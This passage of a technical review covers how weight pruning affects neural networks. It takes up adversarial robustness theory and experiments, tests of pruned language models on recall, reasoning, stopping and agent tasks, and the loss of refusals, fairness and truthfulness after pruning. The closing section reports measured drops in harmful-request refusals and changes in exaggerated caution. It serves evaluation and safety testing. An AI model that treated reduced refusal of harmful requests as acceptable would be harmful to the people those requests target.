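| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Largest amplification | Average squared amplification, random direction |
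|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The second layer is easy to compress, because three of its four directions contribute nothing. But an attacker who changes the input by 0.1 in the remaining direction moves the output by 0.2, twice as much as in the first layer. Random noise has the same average squared effect on both layers (last column), so a test with random noise could miss this difference.

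For pruning whole neurons, the corresponding quantity is the largest absolute row sum,

$$\lVert W \rVert_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}| ,$$

where row $i$ holds the weights into neuron $i$. It gives the largest possible change in any neuron's output, before the activation function, when every input may change by up to one. If a few neurons hold most of a layer's weight, the others are easy to remove, but those few can react strongly to an attack.

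To connect compressibility to sensitivity, Barsbey and colleagues prove that for a layer of width $h$,

$$\lVert W \rVert_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma} \cdot \frac{\sqrt h}{k} \cdot \lVert W \rVert_F .$$

Here $k$ is the number of dominant singular values, $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the share of the total that lies outside them, and $\beta_\sigma$ measures how unequal the dominant values are. The bound is higher when there are fewer dominant values. In the example, it rises from 1 for the first layer, with $k=4$, to 4 for the second, with $k=1$. The real amplification only doubles, so the bound exaggerates the change.

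Sensitivity can build up from layer to layer, but only if each layer responds to the direction that the previous one amplifies. The full theory includes a correction for this. In a small network with two hidden layers, the resulting bound was about ten times larger than the measured difference between adversarial and ordinary loss, but the two were closely correlated (0.947).

### Experiments on compressible networks

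Barsbey and colleagues tested the theory by adding a training penalty that pushes a network to concentrate its strength in a few neurons or directions. As they increased the penalty, accuracy under adversarial attack fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but didn't remove the effect.

The split between clean and robust accuracy was especially large when they fine-tuned a Swin transformer on SVHN:

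| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 30.1 points. In a similar experiment on a ViT, another transformer, robust accuracy also fell sharply, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.0% to 82.9%, so the damage was easier to notice.

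They also checked whether attacks use the concentrated directions. In a network with one hidden layer, attacks on the ordinary version spread over all 20 of the strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible version focused on a few. On one image, PGD reached a dominant direction within six steps. An attack with access only to the network's outputs reached the same direction after about 200 steps. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single pattern of changes fools the network on many images.

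Most of these experiments compare unpruned networks that differ in how easily they could be pruned. Barsbey and colleagues chose this design so that the details of a particular pruning method would not affect the comparison. The results support the theory about concentration, but the experiments don't measure the effect of deleting weights.

In a smaller experiment that did involve pruning, the researchers adversarially trained two ResNet-18s, one of them with the compressibility penalty, and removed increasing numbers of filters from each. The penalised network never matched the clean or robust accuracy of the unpruned, unpenalised one. As they removed more filters, however, it kept much more of both than the other network did. Training for compressibility could therefore give a more robust final model when heavy pruning is necessary, even though it makes the network less robust before pruning.

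The theory mainly concerns structured pruning. In one experiment, a penalty that pushed individual weights toward zero offset the harm from concentrating strength in a few neurons. It didn't help when the strength was concentrated in a few singular directions.

### A proof that pruning cannot hurt, and its limits

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The attacker alters what the policy observes, for example the reported position of a robot's leg, by at most $\epsilon$. If $V$ is the policy's expected total reward without an attack and $\tilde V$ is the total under the best possible attack, they prove that

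$$V - \tilde V \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \epsilon ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $c$ don't depend on the network's weights. For activation functions such as ReLU, which never enlarge a difference, the sensitivity term is a product over the layers:

$$\tilde L = \prod_\ell \min\Big\{ \lVert W_\ell \rVert_F,\ \sqrt{\lVert W_\ell \rVert_1 \lVert W_\ell \rVert_\infty} \Big\} .$$

The norm $\lVert W \rVert_1$ is the largest absolute column sum. Every quantity in the formula depends only on the absolute values of the weights, so setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these quantities and therefore can't worsen the bound on the damage from an attack.

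That much is correct, but the true amplification of a layer is its spectral norm, and the formula replaces this with larger quantities that are easier to control. The spectral norm itself can rise when a weight disappears. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

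| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 1.73 |
| Root of column sum times row sum | 2 | 2 |
| Value used in the bound | 2 | 1.73 |
| Spectral norm | 1.41 | 1.62 |

Deleting the weight improves the bound on amplification by 13%. However, the largest real amplification grows by 14%, because the weight was negative and had partly cancelled the effect of another input.

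Using the absolute row sum on its own avoids this problem for a single layer, because deleting a weight can never raise the sum. But pruning can make a whole network more vulnerable even when no layer's row sum increases. Suppose two neurons both copy the input, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is zero whatever the attacker does. Deleting one of the two connections to the output gives the attacker complete control of it.

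A smaller upper bound doesn't by itself mean that fewer attacks will succeed. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, and that pruning need not improve a tighter bound based on the network's local behaviour. The paper's title and some of its wording still overstate the theorem, which covers the guarantee and not the policy's actual robustness.

The theorem also concerns only the difference an attack makes, so a useless policy can satisfy it perfectly. If every weight is zero, the policy ignores its observations, and an attacker can't make it any worse. Pedley and colleagues account for this with a second bound, which adds a term for the performance lost through pruning.

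Their experiments are more encouraging than these objections might suggest. They trained policies to control three simulated robots and pruned them during training. For each robot and method, they then looked for the sparsity with the best average of normal and attacked performance. With magnitude pruning, the results relative to an unpruned policy were:

| Robot | Best sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
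|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results favours pruning, and the gains varied between training runs. In a separate comparison of the worst of the five runs, magnitude-pruned policies scored 0.53 times the unpruned baseline on Walker2d and 0.92 times on Hopper. The policies were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, so the results are weak evidence about large image classifiers.

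Pruning can also increase the share of images on which a classifier is provably robust. Sehwag and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for provable robustness at a perturbation budget of 2/255. They could certify correct answers on 45.5% of CIFAR-10 images before pruning and 46.1% after removing 90% of the weights. The gain is small, but both figures are proven, so a stronger attack could not lower them as it could lower accuracy measured by running an attack.

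### Separating removal from training

Much of the dispute comes from treating three changes as one: deleting weights, training a network to become sparse, and retraining it after pruning.

Deleting weights can by itself raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on which weights are removed. Sehwag and colleagues used learned scores to remove half the weights of a normally trained VGG-16 and left the rest unchanged. Its robust accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0% to 43.5%. Removing half the weights of an adversarially trained VGG-16 in the same way lowered robust accuracy only from 51.9% to 51.4%. The scores came from training on attacked images, so these results don't show that ordinary pruning would do the same.

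Training a network with a sparsity penalty can harm it before pruning begins, as happened with the Swin transformer. Comparing the pruned network only with its unpruned parent would miss this harm, because the parent already has it. The right comparison is with a network trained without the penalty.

Fine-tuning after pruning can widen the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it. As they removed more filters, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even with adversarial fine-tuning. They regard fine-tuning as a separate source of vulnerability. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning restores clean accuracy more easily than robustness.

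An engineer can tell these effects apart by measuring clean and robust accuracy on four versions of the network: the parent, the pruned network before retraining, the pruned network after retraining, and an unpruned copy of the parent given the same retraining. If the unpruned copy loses as much robustness as the pruned network, the retraining probably caused the loss, and a better pruning criterion won't fix it.

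## Testing what a pruned language model can recall, write and work out

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one label per picture, a language model in use writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, each of which depends on those it has already written. The two usual measures for pruned language models, perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, make the task much easier. A perplexity test supplies the correct text before every token. In a multiple-choice test, the model is given the correct answer and only has to rank it above a few alternatives.

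### How a lost answer can escape both measures

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and pruning shifts its probabilities like this:

| Next word | Parent | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Perth, Hobart, Darwin | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |

A user who asks the pruned model for the capital of Australia now gets "Sydney". The same model still picks Canberra on a multiple-choice question that offers Canberra, Perth, Hobart and Darwin. It would fail only if the list included Sydney, so the score depends on whether the test's author anticipated this mistake.

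When the probability of the correct token falls from 0.50 to 0.30, its surprise, $-\ln p$, rises by $\ln(0.50/0.30) \approx 0.51$. If this happens to one token in 100 and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises only from 8.00 to 8.04. In the coding study described earlier, perplexity even improved in one model that could solve far fewer problems.

### How small losses add up over many steps

Long tasks magnify small losses. If a task has $n$ steps, all of which must be right, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$:

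| Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 98% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

A single-step test would show a loss of one point, but a user's success rate on 50-step tasks would fall by 24 points.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, and a model can go back and correct a mistake. A model that is 98% accurate per step and corrects half its mistakes does as well as one that is 99% accurate and corrects none. But pruning may also weaken the ability to correct mistakes, so the only reliable check is to run whole tasks.

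### Recalling facts and reading them from the prompt

In 2023, two groups found that pruned models lose facts well before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) assembled a set of tests called LLM-KICK and ran it on pruned versions of Vicuna, a family of chat models. They counted a pruned model as matching the original model if its score fell by no more than 5%.

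On trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, several pruning methods met this standard at 20 to 25% sparsity, but none did at 30 to 35%. Perplexity did not change significantly up to 45 to 60% sparsity. Semi-structured patterns such as 2:4 did worst, losing half the score or more.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, pruned models stopped matching their unpruned originals in a similar range, about 20 to 40% sparsity. Beyond that point, scores fell more gradually, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to the model selecting an answer instead of writing one. Scores fell further in the humanities and social sciences than in science and engineering.

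Pruned models still performed well at 50% sparsity or more when the prompt included documents containing the answer, and they could still summarise text. Heavier pruning reduced performance more with long contexts than with short ones.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, separated memory from reading more carefully. They pruned OPT, LLaMA and Pythia models of up to 33 billion parameters with SparseGPT and Wanda. They also allowed a relative loss of 5%, so a model that scored 60% could fall to 57%. With SparseGPT, the average results for two OPT and two LLaMA models were:

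| Task | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Other fact questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia with a supporting passage | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a supporting passage | 60% |
| Questions whose passage contradicts the real fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

The passages contradict real facts so that a model can't answer correctly from memory. The correct response is the made-up answer in the passage. Forgetting the real fact could make the task easier, which may partly explain why models tolerated the most pruning on it.

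Calibration may partly explain why pruned models lose facts before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. A particular novelist's name probably appears nowhere in the 128 sequences of web text used for calibration, whereas the model has to use earlier words in all of them. But the pruning method can't be the whole cause, because Jin and colleagues compared unpruned models of different sizes and found that fact recall also declined first as models got smaller.

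Newer models show the same weakness. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, repeated part of LLM-KICK on two Qwen3 models. They had another language model decide how much to prune from each layer, and compared the result with magnitude pruning to the 2:4 pattern:

| Model | Pruning | Trivia from memory | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 50.6% | 77.4% | 9.7 |
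| | 43%, varied by layer | 25.2% | 56.7% | 19.1 |
| | 2:4, magnitude | 0.2% | 31.4% | 103.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 32.4% | 71.3% | 13.6 |
| | 46%, varied by layer | 2.1% | 44.4% | 39.4 |
| | 2:4, magnitude | 0.2% | 26.0% | 319.8 |

With the better method, the 4B model kept 6% of its trivia score and 62% of its MMLU score, or 42% of the MMLU points above the 25% expected from guessing. Perplexity nearly tripled, which showed damage, but an engineer could not have learned from perplexity or MMLU that the model could hardly answer trivia questions any more. The 2:4 results are a weak baseline for the new method, because magnitude pruning without retraining does badly on language models and Kodathala and Vunnam didn't test SparseGPT.

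### Answers a model can choose but no longer write

A wrong answer after pruning can mean that the model has lost the information, or that it now ranks another answer slightly above the right one. Wen and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by asking the same questions in different formats. They pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using English web text for calibration, and tested it on TyDiQA, a question set in nine languages. Accuracy on freely written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

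They then took 200 questions per language and used three formats:

1. The model writes an answer, always taking the most likely next token (greedy decoding).
2. The prompt lists the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model writes its choice.
3. The model writes nothing. The researchers compute the probability of each of the four answers and count the highest as its choice.

To compare the losses fairly, they divided each drop in accuracy by the accuracy that format could lose. The average relative drop was 0.21 for free answers, 0.10 with the list in the prompt and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring.

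The most direct evidence comes from questions that the parent had answered correctly both freely and by multiple choice. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it for this share of them:

| Language | Chosen but no longer written |
|---|---|
| English | 12% |
| Russian | 34% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Bengali | 50% |

Lucky guesses can't explain most of these cases. The pruned model failed few questions in both formats, whereas if it had been guessing among four options, it would have failed about three in both for every one it got right only by multiple choice. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer only lowered the overall share from 27.2% to 26.5%.

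For questions that the pruned model could answer only when given options to choose from, Wen and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the first token of the right answer. The median rank was 3.5 out of a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions that the parent had also failed, the median was 17. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the parent wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", but the pruned model ranked the first token of the expected answer third. The scoring was strict, since it marked the pruned model's answer wrong even though 1427 is in the 15th century.

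If the right answer is only a few places down, a less greedy search should find it. On 100 questions per language, the researchers drew ten random answers to each and checked whether any was right:

| | Parent | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten samples correct | 57.0% | 56.3% |

By the second measure, pruning caused almost no loss. This shows that the pruned model can still produce the right answer, but not that it is usable, because a user who receives ten different answers doesn't know which one is right.

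Adding one worked example to the prompt is a more practical remedy. It reduced the accuracy gap between the parent and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Some of the original gap may have come from the form of the answers, because an example also shows the model how long an answer should be.

In other cases the information seems to be gone. With ten samples, the pruned model correctly answered 59% of the Swahili questions it had failed, but only 12% of those in Bengali and Telugu. The example also helped little in Bengali, narrowing the gap only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. Yet Bengali had the largest share of answers that the model could still choose, so choosing the right answer doesn't prove that the model is close to producing it unaided. In the smallest Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much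 as accuracy on free answers.

Pruned models from two other families also chose answers that they no longer wrote, at rates of 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, against 28.1% for Qwen3-8B. Every prompt contained the passage that the question was about, so the study measures reading and writing in nine languages, and its encouraging results don't contradict the heavy losses on facts recalled from memory. The small English loss agrees with the earlier finding that pruned models can still read answers from a passage at 50% sparsity, but the Swahili loss shows that this finding doesn't hold in every language.

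### Whether loss on one ability predicts loss on another

Testing every ability at every sparsity takes a lot of computation, so a formula that predicts the losses would be useful. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for one covering maths, code and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. For each ability, they took 64 problems with reference answers and measured the average of $-\ln p$ over the answer's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. This average is the logarithm of the perplexity on the answers, so an increase of 0.1 raises that perplexity by about 11%.

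They fitted the formula to Pythia models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training and pruned by magnitude to between 10% and 40% sparsity. For sparsity $s$, the predicted increase in loss on ability $c$ is

$$\Delta L_c = A_c \left(\frac{s}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma_c} .$$

$A_c$ is the increase at 30% sparsity, which the formula estimates from the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its loss before pruning. The exponent $\gamma_c$ is 3.75 for maths and 3.05 for code. Doubling sparsity from 20% to 40% therefore multiplies the increase by about 13 for maths and 8 for code, so a harmless first cut is weak evidence that a second cut of the same size will be harmless.

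Maths and code loss follow nearly the same curve. Question answering doesn't follow it, and its loss can even fall as sparsity rises. Cheng and colleagues also measured 14 public models, which shows how much the pattern varies. At 30% sparsity, the changes in loss for five of them were:

| Model | Maths | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 |
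| Gemma-3-12B | +0.68 | +0.46 | +0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.68 | +0.77 | +2.89 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 |

Testing a pruned Gemma-4-31B only on maths would miss most of the damage to question answering. A larger model also does not always tolerate more pruning. The 27B Gemma's performance collapsed at a sparsity that the 12B version tolerated.

The damage depends heavily on the pruning criterion. At 50% sparsity, Gemma 3 4B's maths loss rose by 7.00 with magnitude pruning and by 0.48 with Wanda. The 50% doesn't cover quite the same weights in both cases, because the magnitude version also pruned the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

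The formula's shape carried over to OLMo-2 models and to Wanda, but its coefficients did not. With coefficients fitted on Pythia, its predictions for OLMo-2 were off by 0.4 to 1.9, more than most of the losses an engineer would accept. Someone with a single model to prune would do better to measure that model directly.

A lower loss also didn't mean better answers. Four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B had a lower question-answering loss than their parent but did not give exactly correct answers more often. The −0.79 for Qwen3-4B is therefore not evidence that pruning improved the model. Like perplexity, this loss can't measure errors that build up as the model writes.

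### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them a hard test for pruning. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned reasoning models with SparseGPT and tested them on four kinds of problem. AIME is a mathematics competition, FOLIO tests formal logic, Temporal Sequences tests reasoning about timetables, and MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts, here without any supporting text. For R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a single run at each sparsity gave:

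| Sparsity | MuSiQue (exact match) | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Someone who tested only on Temporal Sequences could approve 60% sparsity, at which the model solved none of the competition problems. Factual recall again declined first, with the MuSiQue score halving between 30% and 40% sparsity. The smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored only 1% on MuSiQue before pruning, so its results on that benchmark can't be used to measure lost knowledge.

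Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy collapses at lower sparsity on harder tests. The answer format may also contribute, since FOLIO and Temporal Sequences offer only a few possible answers, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

Quantization did far less harm than pruning. Over three runs, the 70B model averaged 65.6% on AIME before compression, 23.3% with half its weights pruned, and between 63.4% and 66.7% with three kinds of 4-bit quantization. The 4-bit weights also take up less memory than half as many weights at 16 bits.

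A pruned reasoning model can take longer to answer than the original model. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning reduces accuracy more for these models than on typical language-modelling tasks, and sometimes makes them write longer reasoning and get worse results. If a pruned model produces tokens 1.4 times as fast but needs 1.6 times as many, each answer takes 14% longer. Lucas and colleagues attribute part of the problem to calibration, because standard methods preserve a layer's output on input text, while a reasoning model mostly processes text it has written itself.

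### Reasoning that doesn't stop

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, looked at what goes wrong inside these long answers. They gave each model up to 16,384 tokens per problem and recorded how often it finished. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, pruned with SparseGPT, the results were:

| Test | Measure | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
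|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder problems | correct | 88.4% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| | finished | 99.0% | 95.4% | 80.2% |
| AIME 2025 | correct | 54.2% | 35.8% | 26.7% |
| | finished | 87.5% | 63.3% | 39.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | correct | 73.2% | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| | finished | 90.8% | 75.8% | 46.6% |

On the programming problems, about 81% of the finished answers were correct both before pruning and at 60% sparsity. This suggests the pruned model mostly failed by not finishing. The comparison makes the pruned model look better than it is, though, because the problems it finishes are probably the easier ones.

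The researchers partly dealt with this by looking only at MATH-500 problems that the parent had solved. As sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of these problems that a 7-billion-parameter model failed to finish rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share it finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished MATH-500 attempts already contained the right answer, which typically appeared after about 2,100 tokens. The model then kept rechecking and repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 let it finish more often on AIME at 50% sparsity, but accuracy hardly changed.

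An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows why a test that supplies the text would miss this failure. They fed the parent's reasoning to the pruned 7B model and measured the probability it gave to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the parent had stopped. At 60% sparsity the probability was still above 0.92, so the pruned model could identify a good stopping point in its parent's text, though it often failed to reach one in text it generated itself. At 70% sparsity the probability dropped to about 0.04, which shows that heavier pruning had also damaged the model's ability to identify the stopping point.

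The models also continued from a point in the parent's reasoning where the answer was already clear. Pruning made them somewhat more likely to start repeating themselves and much less likely to stop once they had. After a paragraph that repeated earlier material, the parent's next paragraph did so too 2.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the 7B model at 50% sparsity.

The pruned model's failure to stop reasoning explains less of the lost accuracy than the paper's title suggests. At 60% sparsity, the 14B model averaged 44.0% over the three tests, against 71.9% for its unpruned parent. Cutting its reasoning short and making it answer raised the average only to 45.7%. Steering its internal activity towards finishing raised the average to 47.1%. Most of the loss remained, either because the reasoning had got worse or because the model doesn't settle on answers it reaches along the way. The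 experiments cover distilled or similarly fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger models and those trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently.

### Agents

Agents call tools, read the results and decide what to do next, so they must handle long contexts and many steps that depend on earlier ones. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) introduced ACBench, which it describes as the first benchmark for how compression affects agents' abilities. ACBench covers carrying out actions, planning workflows, understanding long contexts and some real-world applications. The paper's experiments used quantization and pruning at default settings, without retraining, so they don't show how well a compressed model would do after careful tuning or retraining.

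Scores on maths and programming problems are a poor substitute for testing the model as an agent. A competition problem provides all the information at the start, while an agent has to cope with results it didn't expect. An agent that repeats itself may also send the same email twice or rerun a command, which is worse than wasting tokens.

### A circuit that favours the wrong name

A small experiment on GPT-2 suggests that pruning can make a model systematically wrong rather than just uncertain. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* tested whether the model could supply the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the names. The attention heads known to perform this task were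 intact, but those that normally copy the recipient's name now favoured the giver's. This is weak evidence for a hidden cost, because perplexity had already risen from 11.5 to 74.6. The experiment also used only one random seed and a model of 117 million parameters, without retraining. The paper describes the pruning inconsistently. According to its methods section, the neurons with the smallest weights were removed, but its explanation of the result depends on those with the largest weights having been removed.

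### A test set for a pruned language model

An engineer can cover these failures with seven tests, running the cheap ones first:

| Test | Material | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | text in every language and subject the model will handle | increase over the parent |
| Facts from memory | TriviaQA or FreebaseQA, free answers, no passage | exact matches |
| Facts from the prompt | the same questions with a passage, then with the passage inside a long document | exact matches at each length |
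| Writing against choosing | at least 200 questions per language, in both formats | answers the model can choose but not write |
| Long reasoning | AIME and the harder MATH-500 problems | correct answers, finished answers, tokens per answer |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench, with the code actually run | problems solved, finished answers |
| Whole tasks | at least 100 tasks from the intended use, with the real tools in a safe copy of the system | tasks completed, steps taken, repeated or invalid actions |

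Perplexity is useful for rejecting a pruned model, but a good score only justifies further testing. Among the remaining tests, factual recall and AIME math problems deserve priority because pruned models failed them at the lowest sparsities.

The original and pruned models need the same prompts, token limit and sampling settings, and these should match the ones planned for use. If the token limit is too low, a model that needs more tokens is marked wrong when it is cut off before answering. With a very high limit, the same model can score well despite using many extra tokens. Recording accuracy separately from the number of finished answers avoids both problems.

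An engineer can use the earlier flip-rate formula to work out how many questions a test needs. With 30 AIME problems and a flip rate of 30%, the engineer can only expect to confirm that the two models are within about 25 points of each other. With 500 problems at the same flip rate, the margin shrinks to about six points. Running each problem several times evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't make 30 problems more representative. TriviaQA's Wikipedia section has 7,993 questions, enough for a margin of about 1.2 points at a flip rate of 20%.

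The pruned model should take the same tests as its parent, a 4-bit version of the parent, and a smaller unpruned model that fits in the same memory. Either of the last two may keep more of what the user needs than the pruned model does. For the pruned model, time and cost per completed task matter more than tokens per second.

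## Testing refusals, bias and truthfulness after pruning

A chat model gains most of its knowledge by training to predict general text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and avoid insulting or misleading people. Pruning can remove some of this behaviour even when the model keeps its knowledge, so engineers have to test the behaviour separately.

### Is behaviour learned late more fragile?

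Headline metrics barely measure whether a model refuses requests it should refuse. The Wikipedia text used to measure perplexity contains no such requests, and MMLU measures only whether answers are correct. Calibration text usually comes from web pages, which contain few or no conversations in which an assistant declines to help. Wanda and SparseGPT may therefore give low scores to weights that matter mainly for refusing, as happened to weight A in the earlier two-weight example.

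In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) offer a version of this explanation. They suggest that safe behaviour depends on a small, scattered set of weights that ordinary text hardly activates, but they did not test this.

If the argument is right, pruning should reduce refusals sooner than it reduces knowledge, and adding refusals to the calibration data should protect them. Both predictions could fail, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and it does so with weights it also uses for ordinary text.

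### The first broad evaluations

The first thorough comparison of pruning and quantization on measures of trust was Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They pruned three 13-billion-parameter models to the 2:4 pattern and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight measures, with higher scores being better. With SparseGPT, some of the changes in points were:

| Model | MMLU | Ethics | Fairness | Toxicity | Stereotypes |
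|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | −13.3 | −14.8 | +1.4 | −10.2 | −10.6 |
| Llama 2 (no chat training) | −18.1 | −13.0 | −0.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| Vicuna | −15.2 | +18.2 | +22.6 | +9.3 | −29.3 |

Quantizing the same models to 8 bits lowered every score by less than three points. Pruning caused much larger changes, and their direction depended on the model. It also lowered MMLU scores by 13 to 26 points across the three pruning methods, so an engineer would have rejected the pruned models without testing their trustworthiness.

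Some apparent gains in such tests are misleading. One 8-bit model seemed to treat men and women more fairly when predicting incomes, but Hong and colleagues found that it had refused to answer more than half the questions.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found a similar problem with toxicity scores. They pruned Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, to between 10% and 60% sparsity. Toxicity scores fell as the models got worse at English. With magnitude pruning, the scores dropped close to zero because the output was no longer language and the classifier detected nothing offensive in it.

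Bias in answers to multiple-choice questions stayed level or rose with every method except magnitude pruning. There were also large changes for particular groups that the average did not show, sometimes after only another 10% of the weights were removed.

They also compared perplexity on African American English and on standard English. The unpruned model already did worse on African American English, and pruning raised perplexity on both without narrowing the gap. Llama 2 13B with half its weights removed still predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. Testing only on standard English would not show how poorly the pruned model predicts African American English.

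*LLMCBench* (2024) also favoured quantization, giving quantized models trust scores above 95 and pruned models scores below 95. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) analysed both techniques, then continued with quantization alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits scored about 63% on trustworthiness, compared with around 50% for small models trained from scratch.

### Refusals in newer models

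*UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on several hundred requests that a model should refuse. It also used XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process. The paper counts a higher XSTest score as better.

| Version | Llama: MMLU | Llama: harmful requests refused | Llama: XSTest | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: harmful requests refused | Qwen: XSTest |
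|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 61.4% | 87.0% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 91.0% | 54.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 85.9% | 51.5% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3% | 80.1% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 81.9% | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 44.0% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 55.6% | 79.4% | 51.5% |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 61.2% | 87.1% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 89.4% | 49.5% |

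Every pruned version refused fewer harmful requests than its parent. But in seven of the eight cases, refusals fell by a smaller share than MMLU scores did, which counts against the first prediction. The exception was Qwen pruned to 50% with SparseGPT, which lost 10% of its refusals and 7% of its MMLU score. The results may overstate how often the most damaged models refused, because the classifier checked for harmful content and would probably label gibberish as safe.

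The pruned Llama models seem to have become less likely to refuse requests in general, since their XSTest scores rose while they refused fewer harmful requests. Qwen pruned to 2:4 sparsity with Wanda got worse on both tests.

NVIDIA made two Minitron models by cutting Llama 3.1 8B to half its size and training the result by distillation. The models kept 92% and 95% of Llama's average score on knowledge tests but lost most of their refusals, refusing only about 36% of the harmful requests. They may not have been trained to refuse during distillation, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of deleting weights. It does show that a knowledge score can badly mislead someone choosing a finished model.

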